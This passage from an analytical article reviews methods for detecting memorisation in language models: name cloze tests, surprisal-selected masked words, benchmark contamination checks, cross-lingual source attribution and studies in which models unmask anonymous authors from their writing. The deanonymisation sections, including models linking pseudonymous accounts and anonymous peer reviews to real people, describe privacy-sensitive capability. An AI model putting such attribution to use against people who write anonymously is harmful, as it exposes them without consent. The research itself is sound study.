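If a model recognised the story and simply named its main character, it would answer "Holmes" even where the correct answer was a neighbour or a greeting. The answers "Thurstan" and "Phileas" in the last row of the table are harder to explain by this shortcut, since neither name is in the book.

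Always guessing "Holmes" would not have reached 59%. According to Freethought Blogs, the story contains "Holmes" 195 times, "Watson" 117 times, "Stapleton" 108 times and "Mortimer" 91 times. Holmes accounts for 38% of those mentions, and would account for less if the other characters were included. Holmes's share of the test items could differ, because they include only passages with a single name, but it would have to be much higher to explain the score.

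A more skilful guesser could do better, for instance by using the dialogue to work out whether Holmes or Watson is speaking. Those two names make up 61% of the occurrences of the same four names, which is close to GPT-4's score. But including the other characters would lower this figure too, and GPT-4 sometimes missed Holmes, which suggests that it was not using this strategy consistently. The blog's author concludes that memorisation is the more likely explanation but not a complete one, which seems right.

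### Scoring the next ten tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tried a short form of prefix probing, which does not depend on names. They reused the items for four books, chosen to cover different combinations of copyright status and popularity: *Pride and Prejudice*, *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, *The Silmarillion* and Chaim Potok's *The Chosen*. They put the missing name back into each passage, gave ChatGPT the first ten tokens and asked it to continue. They then scored how much of its next ten tokens overlapped with the book.

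Knowing the characters helps much less here. A model that recognises *The Silmarillion* can name somebody from Middle-earth, but it still has to produce the words Tolkien wrote next. Scoring ten tokens for each of 100 passages also gives 1,000 scored tokens per book instead of 100 names, which should make it easier to tell low-scoring books apart.

Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.77. ChatGPT did worse on the ten-token test for *The Silmarillion* than its name cloze score for the book would suggest, which is consistent with it guessing names from Tolkien's other work.

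For a baseline, the researchers used an unpublished novel that ChatGPT could not have seen. The share of matching tokens was 0.005 for this novel and 0.038, more than seven times as high, for the lowest-scoring of the four published books.

The researchers call this a pilot, and it covered only four books and one model. With four books, a correlation of 0.77 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about 23% of the time even if the two tests were unrelated (assuming an ordinary linear correlation and normally distributed scores). The unpublished novel was also a poor match for the other books, because its author wrote it in Chinese and the researchers machine-translated it into English. Some of the gap between 0.005 and 0.038 could come from this difference in style, since ordinary published prose may be easier for a model to continue than machine-translated prose. Zhang and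 colleagues suggest repeating the test with a manuscript by a native English writer.

Ten tokens is also short enough that a model can complete some passages from its knowledge of English. A low score doesn't rule out memorisation, because the first ten tokens of a passage may not be enough to prompt a model to recall text it has memorised.

### High scores that the shortcut does not explain

The shortcut does not account for every high score. The 22 books at the top of Chang and colleagues' ranking all scored at least 49% with GPT-4, well above the 29.48% that naming the main character would achieve on an average book. *Pride and Prejudice* scored 62%. If its main character were the answer as often as in the average book, and GPT-4 fell back on her name whenever it did not know the answer, it would still have needed to know

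(0.62 − 0.2948) / (1 − 0.2948) ≈ 0.46,

or 46% of the missing names, in some other way. The true figure depends on how often "Elizabeth" is the answer in that book. It would also be lower if GPT-4 could often tell from the context which character to name, as with Grover the satyr.

Srivastava and colleagues measured how often a model recognises the book a passage comes from, which allows a similar estimate. With the name hidden, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 identified the book 43.8% of the time and filled in the missing name 22.8% of the time. If it did so only by naming the main character of every book it recognised, the main character would have to be the answer to 52% of the passages it recognised. That seems too high for a collection in which the researchers had tried to balance the names, although a model may recognise a book's world without being able to give the right title.

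Fame alone cannot explain BERT's results either. It scored 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey* and zero on *Alice* and *Pride and Prejudice*, which are at least as famous. The Freethought Blogs post reports that BookCorpus, part of BERT's training data, contains Ian Fleming's *Casino Royale* and *From Russia with Love*, on which BERT scored 3% each, but not *Pride and Prejudice*. Jia and Nagaraj found that being in Books3 raised scores most for little-known books, which would have had fewer summaries and reviews for a model to learn from.

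In both cases, the text of the books seems to have affected the score. But training on a novel also teaches a model about the characters and the author's style, which could raise the score by improving the model's guesses. If a model repeatedly named minor characters correctly in passages where neither the plot nor the context singles them out, that would be strong evidence that it remembers the sentences themselves.

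## How can a cloze test be built when a text has no character names?

News reports, textbooks and exam questions rarely have characters, so a name cloze is little help in testing whether a model has memorised them. The tester has to find other words that are hard to guess. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a small second model to pick them out.

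### Finding words that are hard to guess

The method relies on surprisal, a measure from information theory. The surprisal of a word *w* in a context *c* is

*I*(*w*) = −log *P*(*w* | *c*),

where *P* is the probability that a model gives the word. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and a word with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. In most research on surprisal, *c* is only the text before the word. In a cloze test it also includes the text after the gap.

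Ravichander and colleagues also tried ranking the words. A word's rank is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary *V* that are more probable in that position:

Rank(*w*) = |{*x* ∈ *V* : *P*(*x* | *c*) > *P*(*w* | *c*)}|.

Surprisal and rank sometimes disagree. Suppose a model gives one wrong word a probability of 99.98% and the right word 0.01%. The right word's surprisal is high (9.2), but its rank is just 1, because only one word is likelier.

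Commercial models often don't reveal their probabilities, so the researchers took them from a reference model, the 110-million-parameter version of BERT. They wanted a small model because small models memorise less. A reference model that had memorised the passage would give even its strangest words a high probability. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Use BERT to score every word in the passage. Keep words with a log-probability below −12 or, in the other version, a rank above 2,000. If there are more than ten, keep the ten most surprising.
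2. Optionally, ask other small models to fill each gap, and drop the words that they can guess.
3. Remove the remaining words one at a time, leaving the rest of the passage intact, and ask the model under test for the missing word.
4. Count the correct answers. A passage of fiction counts as memorised if the model recovers at least two words.

The probability threshold is very strict. If the logarithms are natural, −12 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 163,000. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so the word's probability has to be roughly a fifth of what it would be if all entries were equally likely.

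Requiring two correct answers protects against a single lucky guess, but only if lucky guesses are rare. If a model that has not memorised the passage has an independent 5% chance of guessing each of ten words correctly, it will get at least two right about 9% of the time. If the chance per word is 10%, that rises to 26%.

To illustrate the method, Ravichander and colleagues use a sentence in which someone taps on the narrator's front door, "and both Jack and I sat perfectly still with our radar humming". Most of these words are fairly predictable, but two stand out, and each gives a separate test item:

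- "both ____ and I sat perfectly still with our radar humming"
- "both Jack and I sat perfectly still with our ____ humming"

Almost any name would fit the first gap. In the second, "radar" is a figure of speech for the pair's alertness, so a reader might think of engines or computers instead. The word is common and only surprising in this sentence. A model that supplies both "Jack" and "radar" has met the threshold for fiction, though "radar" is the better evidence because Jack is a common name.

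The method also selects words that are rare everywhere. This may be an advantage, because *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that a small model with 20 million parameters tended to memorise training texts more when they contained more rare words. But a model that recognises the book can easily guess some of the selected words, such as "Silmarils", the jewels at the centre of *The Silmarillion*. Knowing the plot wouldn't help it guess another selected word, "hexagon", which comes from a passage where the speaker tells someone that they are so far from her inner circle that they're "basically a hexagon".

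### Results on novels

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on 8,000 passages. About half came from popular books, which they assumed the models had memorised. The rest came from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the missing words against prefix probing, in which the model continues a passage from its first 50 words. They scored each continuation by counting how many words it shared with the original in the same order.

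In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that came from the popular books, and recall is the share of popular-book passages that the test flagged. Flagging passages at random would give a precision of about 50%.

| Method | GPT-4: precision / recall | GPT-3.5: precision / recall | Llama 2 70B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix probing | 56.8% / 63.6% | 53.3% / 69.7% | 53.2% / 34.7% |
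| Masked names | 82.2% / 75.3% | 83.1% / 47.2% | 75.8% / 29.6% |
| Masked low-probability words | 81.9% / 61.8% | 75.8% / 11.7% | 64.9% / 8.5% |
| Masked high-rank words | 82.6% / 63.9% | 73.5% / 10.5% | 64.4% / 7.0% |

For GPT-4, the words that BERT picked were about as precise as character names, so the test can work on a text that has no names. These words detected very little for the two weaker models. Prefix probing was barely better than chance in this experiment.

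At a precision of 82%, 18% of the flagged passages are false alarms. The test wrongly flagged about 16% of the passages from 2023, calculated from the figures for masked names and the roughly equal split. If only one passage in ten came from a memorised book, the same test would have a precision of about 34%, so most of the passages it flagged would be false alarms.

The comparison also favours the method. The unseen books were all from 2023, so the popular novels were the only ones where GPT-4 could guess a name by recognising the book. The paper's examples of correct answers include "Emma" in *Emma* and "Arthur" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Unlike the 2023 name cloze, this test allowed other names in the passage, and the *Emma* item mentions Harriet, Mr Martin and Miss Woodhouse, whose first name is Emma.

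Testers who can read a model's probabilities have a more precise option. For Llama 2 70B, the researchers also scored each passage using the 5% of its tokens that the model gave the lowest probability. On the same books, this score reached 99.5% precision at 10% recall. The researchers recommend using probabilities wherever they are available.

### Results on news articles

Ravichander and colleagues then compared 100 CNN articles from 2023 with 100 articles that the *New York Times* had cited in its lawsuit as examples of memorisation. This time they also tried the optional filter, using two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and Alpaca.

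The results were much weaker. With high-rank words and no filter, precision for GPT-4 was 64.7% and recall was 44%. The test flagged 44 *Times* articles and 24 CNN articles. The filter raised precision to 70% but left only 14 *Times* articles and 6 CNN articles flagged, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap between 44 and 24 is harder to explain by chance, but memorised wording may not be the cause. GPT-4 could have learned about the events in the *Times* articles from other newspapers. The CNN articles were mostly about events after GPT-4's training data ended, so it had less background knowledge to help it guess.

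On GPT-3.5, prefix probing did best, with a precision of 59.8%, and none of the surprising-word tests did much better than chance. On GPT-4, prefix probing had a precision of only 46.7%, although the newspaper's exhibit was based on near-exact copies of its articles. When the researchers ran their test in May 2024, the models no longer reproduced the articles exactly. The researchers suspect that this was due to further training or an output filter.

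### Missing words and wrong answers in benchmarks

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces two tests for benchmark questions, neither of which needs names or a reference model's probabilities.

In one method, ChatGPT picks the most informative word in a question and the tester removes it. For example, the tester removes "fortune" from "Where did fortune cookies originate?" Deng and colleagues point out that many other words could go before "cookies", such as "sweet" or "chocolate chip". But an informative word can still be an obvious guess, as "fortune" is in a question about where a kind of cookie comes from.

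On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, GPT-4 recovered 17% of these words and Claude 2 recovered 23%. When the prompt included the web address of the question's source, the scores rose to 29% and 37%. The address may have helped the models recall the benchmark, but it may also have given them the answer. For example, the address of a page about fortune cookies could easily contain the missing word.

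The other test removes a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question, and the model has to supply it from the question and the remaining options. A model that understands the subject can work out the right answer, but it should struggle to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong one. Deng and colleagues left out questions with very similar options and questions with simple ones, such as "true" and "false" or mathematical symbols.

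On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, ChatGPT reproduced 52% of the missing options exactly and GPT-4 reproduced 57%. Neither scored above 12% on any of the five other benchmarks. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B scored 0% and 1% on MMLU. The gap between MMLU and the other benchmarks is decent evidence that the OpenAI models had seen MMLU, because general knowledge should have helped them on the others too.

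Individual successes are less convincing. For example, ChatGPT correctly supplied "Drug traffickers" as a missing wrong answer to a question about which option is not a non-state actor that threatens the United States (the right answer is China). Drug traffickers are one of the first examples a well-informed person might give, though Deng and colleagues consider the match unlikely unless ChatGPT had seen the question.

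As a check, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained the finished model further) on the MMLU test questions, and its scores on both tests rose to nearly 100%. So the tests can detect a thoroughly contaminated model, but the check does not measure how often an equally capable model would succeed on questions it had never seen.

### A model contaminated on purpose

Ravichander and colleagues measured both rates on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions that experts wrote and released in 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended. They tested GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning it on the questions. They compared their method with Deng and colleagues' informative words, but not with the masked wrong answers.

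| How the missing words were chosen | Words tested | Recovered before fine-tuning | Recovered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative words (Deng and colleagues) | 448 | 38.8% | 88.8% |
| Low-probability words | 448 | 17.0% | 89.5% |
| High-rank words | 448 | 12.3% | 66.1% |
| Low-probability words, filtered | 258 | 6.6% | 84.8% |
| High-rank words, filtered | 207 | 7.2% | 78.6% |

After fine-tuning, the model recovered informative words and low-probability words about equally often, but its scores on the two had differed greatly before it. At that point, GPT-3.5 filled in nearly two-fifths of the informative words in questions it had almost certainly never seen, so a score of 39% on another benchmark would be no reason to suspect contamination.

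Dividing the score after fine-tuning by the score before shows roughly how strongly a correct answer suggests that the model was trained on the text. After fine-tuning, the model was 2.3 times as likely to recover an informative word, 5.3 times as likely to recover a low-probability word, and about 13 times as likely to recover a low-probability word that had passed the filter. The filter removed 190 words, about 59 of which GPT-3.5 had guessed before it was trained on the benchmark.

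These ratios are too optimistic for text from a model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning trains the model on a small set of questions just before the test, often several times. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), a study of deliberate contamination, repeated the benchmark three times among 20,000 other examples even in its "mild" version. In pretraining, a question may appear once among an enormous number of other texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work on the Pythia models in which standard tests of whether a text was in the training data did barely better than chance. That work attributed the result to the size of the corpus, to training on most of it only about once, and to near-copies that blur the line between seen and unseen text. A cloze test could therefore recover almost 90% of the words after fine-tuning and still miss most questions that appeared once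 in pretraining.

### When knowledge fills the gap

Ravichander and colleagues next tried their method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. GPT-4 recovered 24 of 105 low-probability words, and 7 of the 51 that passed the filter. The researchers call this slight evidence of contamination. In their example, GPT-4 correctly filled the blank in "Which of these is produced during ____?" with "photosynthesis".

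But a model could give that answer without having seen the question. School science has only a few processes that commonly follow "produced during", and photosynthesis is probably the best known. Another of their examples is a question about what to expect if ____ is added to zinc. The missing term is hydrochloric acid, and adding it to zinc is a standard classroom experiment. With only seven correct answers left after filtering, a few items like these could account for the whole result. Even at GPT-3.5's rate on the unseen GPQA questions, a tester would expect three or four correct answers.

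These words had high surprisal under BERT because it is a small model from 2018. Surprisal depends on the model used to measure it, and a tester needs to know how easily the model under test could guess the word if it had never seen the text. Suppose BERT gives a word a probability of 1 in 200,000, but a stronger model could guess it one time in five. With ten such words, the stronger model would get two right on average, enough to flag a passage of fiction that it had never seen.

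A stronger reference model would help with this but could create the opposite problem. It may have memorised the passage, and would then rate the best test words as easy. The filter involves the same trade-off. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties. Their filter models had about 7 billion parameters, and a word those models could not guess may be easy for the leading models of 2026 to infer.

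### Benchmark tests on newer models

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied both of Deng and colleagues' ideas to 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They flagged a question if the model recovered the longest suitable word in it or reproduced at least half the words of a missing wrong answer. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. A web search that looked for overlapping wording together with the right answer flagged 13.8% of the same questions.

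Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions. But they compare the scores with random guessing, which they put at about 0.002% for a missing word. A model that knows English and some science does far better than that, and choosing the longest word as the missing one doesn't exclude words that are easy to guess. Without a score on comparable unseen questions, we can't tell whether the 72.5% reflects memorisation or general knowledge.

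One of their models, DeepSeek-R1, reproduced none of the missing words or options exactly, but partly matched 76.6% of the options, more than any other model. They interpret this as a distinct form of memorisation, in which the model stores ideas without their wording. A fault in how they collected its answers seems more likely, because the other five models each recovered at least half of the missing words, and DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in their study, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

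*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on filling in masked wrong answers from three existing benchmarks and from new, unseen questions on machine learning and finance. All three models did substantially better on the existing benchmarks, which is what contamination would produce. They also correctly filled in a small share of the missing options in the new questions. Islam and colleagues suspect this is because some sets of options follow a pattern. The test included numerical options, and a model given 10%, 20% and 30% might well produce 40%.

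Another possible reason is that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the new questions, which Claude Opus 4.6 then checked, so the researchers were partly asking Gemini to guess the wrong answers it had written. That would have raised its score on the new questions and made the gap smaller. On the other hand, the older benchmarks may have more predictable options.

Comparing similar models on the same questions avoids some of these problems. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* scores how closely models reproduce masked wrong answers, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.67 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.08. Two models of the same size are unlikely to differ that much in general knowledge, so contamination is a better explanation here than it is for GPT-4's "photosynthesis". But Llama may also have scored low because it ignored the instructions. Deng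 and colleagues found that many open models did this, giving the right answer instead of the missing wrong one.

### Can these tests tell old papers from new ones?

In April 2026, Janicki and colleagues tried three other tests besides the name cloze on their old and new texts. They scored each test by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5. On scientific papers, the name cloze scored between 0.50 and 0.56, depending on the model, and none of the other tests exceeded 0.57.

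The more capable models recognised more old text, but they also guessed better on new text. GPT-3.5 filled in 40% of the names in papers from 2020 and 30% in papers from after its training data ended, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in 64% and 60%. In another test, the model had to tell the original passage from three paraphrases. Claude picked correctly for 92% of the old papers, but also for 82% of the new ones.

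Removing every name from a passage, instead of just one, produced a more consistent difference: all six models did better on the older papers. GPT-4o recovered 40% of the names in the older papers and 32% in the newer ones, and Claude 46% and 36%. Janicki and colleagues regard this as their best evidence of memorisation. But knowledge of the field would produce the same gap, because papers from 2020 mention people, instruments and datasets that a model could know from many other sources, while papers from 2024 and 2025 may mention some that did not exist when its training data ended. The six results are also not independent, because all the models were tested on the same passages.

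A newer approach tries to get more information from each query than whether the answer is right or wrong. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates how probable each word is for a commercial model from the continuations the model generates. The method detected an average of 42% of seen texts when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen ones. That is far better than older methods did in the 2026 comparison, though the two studies did not use the same models and texts. A probability estimate still does not solve the "photosynthesis" problem, since a word can be highly probable either because the model remembers the sentence or because it knows the subject.

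## What does it show when a model names the work or author of a passage?

As the *Christmas Carol* example showed, a model can name the source of a passage without recalling its wording. It may identify the source from a stored copy of the text, or from a character, a setting, the subject or the author's style.

### How the test works

In the OWL experiment, Srivastava and colleagues gave models passages from 20 well-known novels and asked which book each passage came from and who wrote it. The prompt states the passage's language and, as in the name cloze, requires a guess, shows a worked example and specifies the answer format.

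An answer counts as correct only if both the title and the author are right. The title can be in English or in the language of the passage. The scoring program ignores accents and accepts answers that are at least 90% similar to the correct one, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Small typing errors therefore pass, but a different form of the same title does not. The researchers list "Nineteen Eighty-Four" for *1984* as an error, although any human marker would accept it.

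Models named the right author but the wrong title about 11% of the time. One model answered *Dune Messiah* for a passage from *Dune*, and a common mistake was to name the wrong *Harry Potter* novel. These answers score zero even though the model evidently recognised something. Accepting the author alone would raise scores but make the task easier.

Some models also didn't always guess, even though they were instructed to. EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European model, answered "unknown" or something similar about 30% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 65 times in the whole experiment. These answers count as wrong, so a low score can partly reflect how often a model didn't guess.

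### Earlier tests on books and poems

Srivastava and colleagues call this task direct probing, a term they take from *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues, 2023). That paper tested the reverse task, giving GPT-3.5 and Claude the title of a bestseller and asking for its text, such as the first page. On average, each model's answers shared more than 50 words with the book, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other.

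A model can name a book without knowing the wording it would need to reproduce the first page. For example, when GPT-3.5 attempted the first page of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, it gave the first sentence correctly and then made up the next one. When Karamolegkou and colleagues asked specifically for the second line, it wrote that a man "had turned eighty-two", where the novel has "this was his eighty-second birthday". They conclude that the right prompt can elicit memorised text, but the model got the man's age right and the wording wrong, which looks at least as much like knowledge of the plot.

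Early work on poems was also mostly about wording. D'Souza and Mimno (2023) studied which poems ChatGPT had memorised. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), memorisation was best explained by whether the poem appeared in the 1983 *Norton Anthology*, a standard student collection. Walsh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could identify a poem's form, such as a sonnet, and found inconclusive signs that memorisation helped. *GhazalBench* (2026), a test using Persian ghazals and Shakespeare's sonnets, groups both studies with work on completing poems from partial cues, which is closer to prefix probing than to source attribution.

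The anthology result probably applies to naming too, because widely copied poems, like widely copied novels, are easier to memorise and to recognise. But a tester can't infer from this whether a model can recite a particular poem it has named.

### Twenty novels in ten languages

OWL contains 3,154 short English passages, about half with exactly one character's name and half with none. Srivastava and colleagues matched each passage with its counterpart in the published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also wanted versions that no model could have seen, so they translated the passages into six languages in which they could find no translation of any of the books: Sesotho, Setswana, Yoruba, Malagasy, Maithili and Tahitian. They made almost all of these new translations with Microsoft Translator. The full dataset has 31,540 passages.

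The models named the source of each passage and, as a separate task, filled in a masked character's name. GPT-4o did best on both.

| Text | Title and author correct | Masked name correct |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translations | 69.4% | 6.3% |

The last row is the most informative. The new translations did not exist until the researchers made them, so GPT-4o's weights could not have stored their wording. GPT-4o still named the book and author for more than two-thirds of these passages.

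GPT-4o might have connected a translated passage with English wording it had memorised. But it might also have recognised a name or a scene, and the 6.3% in the last column suggests it could rarely recall the details of the sentence, though clumsy translations or a weak grasp of the language would also lower that figure. Srivastava and colleagues describe the result as cross-lingual memorisation. Knowledge of the books clearly carried over between languages, but this is not verbatim memorisation of the passages in the prompt.

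The results for OLMo, whose training data is reportedly only in English, also suggest that the models did not need to understand a passage to name its source. OLMo named the source of more than 22% of passages in five of the six new languages. A model trained on hardly any Tahitian could still have recognised the characters' names, which translations into languages with the Latin alphabet often leave unchanged.

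In a third task, prefix probing, the models continued a passage from its first half. Srivastava and colleagues scored the continuations with ChrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words two texts share. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 25.4 on English passages containing a name, while the average across models on the unseen novels from 2024 was 18.7. So Llama named the source of 76% of the famous passages, but its continuations were only a little closer to the original text than the models' continuations of the unseen novels were. The comparison is rough because the first score is for one model and the second is an average over several. An average score can also be low even if the model reproduced a few passages closely.

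An audio version of GPT-4o also recognised recordings of the English passages read aloud by a speech program, naming up to 75.5% of the sources and filling in up to 15.9% of the names.

Compressing Llama 70B's weights from 16 bits each to 8 lowered its score on the new translations by 25 percentage points, but compressing them to 4 bits lowered it by only 2.5. Heavier compression normally does more damage, so the 25-point drop may have more to do with that particular 8-bit version than with memory.

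### Names, vocabulary and word order

Srivastava and colleagues then removed possible clues from the passages. Hiding the one character's name greatly changed how often the models named the source, on average.

| Text | Name visible | Name masked |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | 63.8% | 33.6% |
| Published translations | 47.2% | 13.3% |
| New machine translations | 36.5% | 6.7% |

One word, a name, accounted for nearly half of the English score and more than four-fifths of the score on the new translations. The models did about as badly on passages that had never contained a name as on those with the name removed, so the gap in the text did not cause the low scores.

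The models still named the source of a third of the English passages that contained no character names, but this doesn't necessarily mean they remembered the wording. On passages of this kind from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, all nine models were right at least 83% of the time. A croquet match with flamingos for mallets is enough to identify that book. On similar passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, two of the nine models were right no more than 3% of the time.

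Srivastava and colleagues also shuffled the words of each passage. A line from *1984*, "Of course if Tom was home he'd put it right in a moment", became "in he'd home Tom a if was of put it moment right course". This lowered the models' scores by only 6 to 7 points on the published translations and 3 to 8 points on the new ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models "rely on memorized patterns rather than true semantic generalization".

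The result seems to fit recognition from vocabulary better than verbatim memory. Verbatim memory is memory of words in a particular order, and shuffling destroys that order but keeps every word, including the name. If the models had been matching passages to stored sentences, shuffling should have greatly reduced their accuracy, but it had far less effect than removing a single name. A capable model could conceivably work out the original order and then recall the sentence, but spotting "Gatsby" among the scrambled words is much easier.

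Word order mattered more in the name cloze, where shuffling lowered the average English score by as much as 11.7 points, a large drop for a task with such low scores. Some of the drop may occur because the model can no longer recall the sentence, but shuffling also makes it harder to infer from context who is speaking or acting.

When the models did not recognise a passage, they apparently guessed a famous book that seemed to fit its language. For Yoruba passages with the name masked, they answered *Things Fall Apart* 2,969 times, although the novel was not in the test and its author, Achebe, was not Yoruba. Other frequent wrong answers were *The No. 1 Ladies' Detective Agency*, which is set in Botswana, for Setswana passages and *Don Quixote* for Spanish ones.

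In English, the models' most common wrong answer was *Pride and Prejudice*, which they gave 535 times for masked passages from other books. The novel was also one of the 20 in the test, so the models probably guessed some of its passages correctly. A correct title is better evidence of memorisation when the model rarely gives that title for other books.

### Can a model name the author of a text it has never read?

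Scholars were identifying authors by their style long before language models existed. The usual methods compare a text with samples from each candidate. According to *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026), these methods are uncomfortably accurate even with many candidates.

Language models can also search for an author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave models internet access or a pool of candidate profiles and had them link pseudonymous accounts to other profiles. In the best case, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Because the models had outside help, these results don't show what their weights contain.

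In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper tried a much simpler test, which she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave unpublished drafts to Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest release, and asked it to guess the author without searching the web. Claude named her as the most likely author after reading 125 words about the Ukrainian television comedy *Servant of the People*. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both prominent bloggers. Claude also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review and a 15-year-old college application essay. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her.

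Piper had never published these drafts, so Claude was very unlikely to have memorised them. It most likely relied on what it had learned from her published work.

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes similar results from the columnist Megan McArdle. To name her as the author, Claude needed 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother.

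Piper and McArdle have both published a great deal. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that the test also worked for him, though he calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. His sample described a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had barely mentioned online, if at all. As a check, he tried his prompt without the sample, and Claude did not name him.

When readers of the LessWrong version of *Claude knows who you are* tried the same passage, some got Stevens's name and others got better-known writers from the same online community. His own success rate fell from about 90% to about 15% in a day, under what he believed were the same conditions. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, he reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that the new model refused more often and never named him correctly. One commenter reported that Opus 4.7 correctly identified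 the author of a text, while Opus 4.8 did not include him in its first 20 guesses, although it had identified him from another text.

We cannot tell from these reports how often the test works. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, a thousand people might try it in a week, and only the ten who succeed will write about it.

### A controlled experiment

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, solved this problem by fixing the set of texts in advance. They collected 18,677 texts that had either never been public or appeared online after 22 September 2026. The models received one text at a time, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates.

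The largest group was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer correctly 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Picking at random from a list of the reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have that list.

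Fable also gave the exact username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for those with none. The pattern was the same for short stories, where Fable named 4% of the authors who had no profile on the book site Goodreads and all of those with more than 10,000 ratings there.

Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. This rating was the best predictor of whether a model could identify the person's writing. Fable correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. The reviews were not in the training data, so the models relied on what they had learned from that data about each author.

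### Topic, account data and famous names

A model may identify an author from clues other than style. Piper's first sample was plainly the start of a political column, which she notes greatly reduces the number of likely authors. A Finnish contributor to the LessWrong discussion found that Claude named him first for several of his articles, but its other guesses were all members of the same online community, often with very different styles. Claude also kept attributing the writing of another Finn he knew in that community to him. Claude may have been recognising the community and the nationality, then naming the best-known person who fits both.

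Desai and colleagues used 34 new papers about language processing to test how much a paper's topic helps a model name its author. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. One of the names belonged to an author of the paper 12% of the time with the keywords and 53% with the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus was right 76% of the time.

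The abstract alone was enough for more than half of the papers. The rise to 76% reflects more than style, since a full paper also describes its data, methods and earlier work in detail. Citations can be a strong clue. Among the published peer reviews in the study, Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

Rewriting a text in a different style helps show how much style contributes to attribution. In one experiment, Gemini disguised the style of each text while keeping its meaning, and then Gemini and Opus were asked to name the author. On a smaller set of private reviews, their accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Wording therefore seems to matter much more in reviews than in papers, where it seems to matter very little, though rewriting may also remove some details of content that help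 identify the author.

Information about the user's account can also reveal the answer. Piper guarded against this by using Claude's incognito mode, repeating the test through the API and asking a friend to try it on his computer. Incognito mode alone would not have been enough, because custom instructions still apply in it. One reader of The Argument kept getting the names of writers listed in his preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude consistently answered "Kelsey Piper". A LessWrong user found that Claude's hidden instructions included his approximate location.

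Desai and colleagues also saw this happen in an early run, when Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that he or she had written. They therefore ran nearly all their tests through the programming interface, so account data cannot explain their main results. The interface also affected refusals, which may be one reason informal tests disagree. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the programming interface.

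A habit of guessing prominent writers is harder to rule out in Piper's case. If Claude tended to answer "Kelsey Piper" for any thoughtful essay by an American liberal, it would be right whenever she ran the test. A reader suggested that Claude may also have learned that Piper likes to set this puzzle, which would make her a good guess whenever someone poses it. When she tried a friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude named two other members of the group, one of them Piper.

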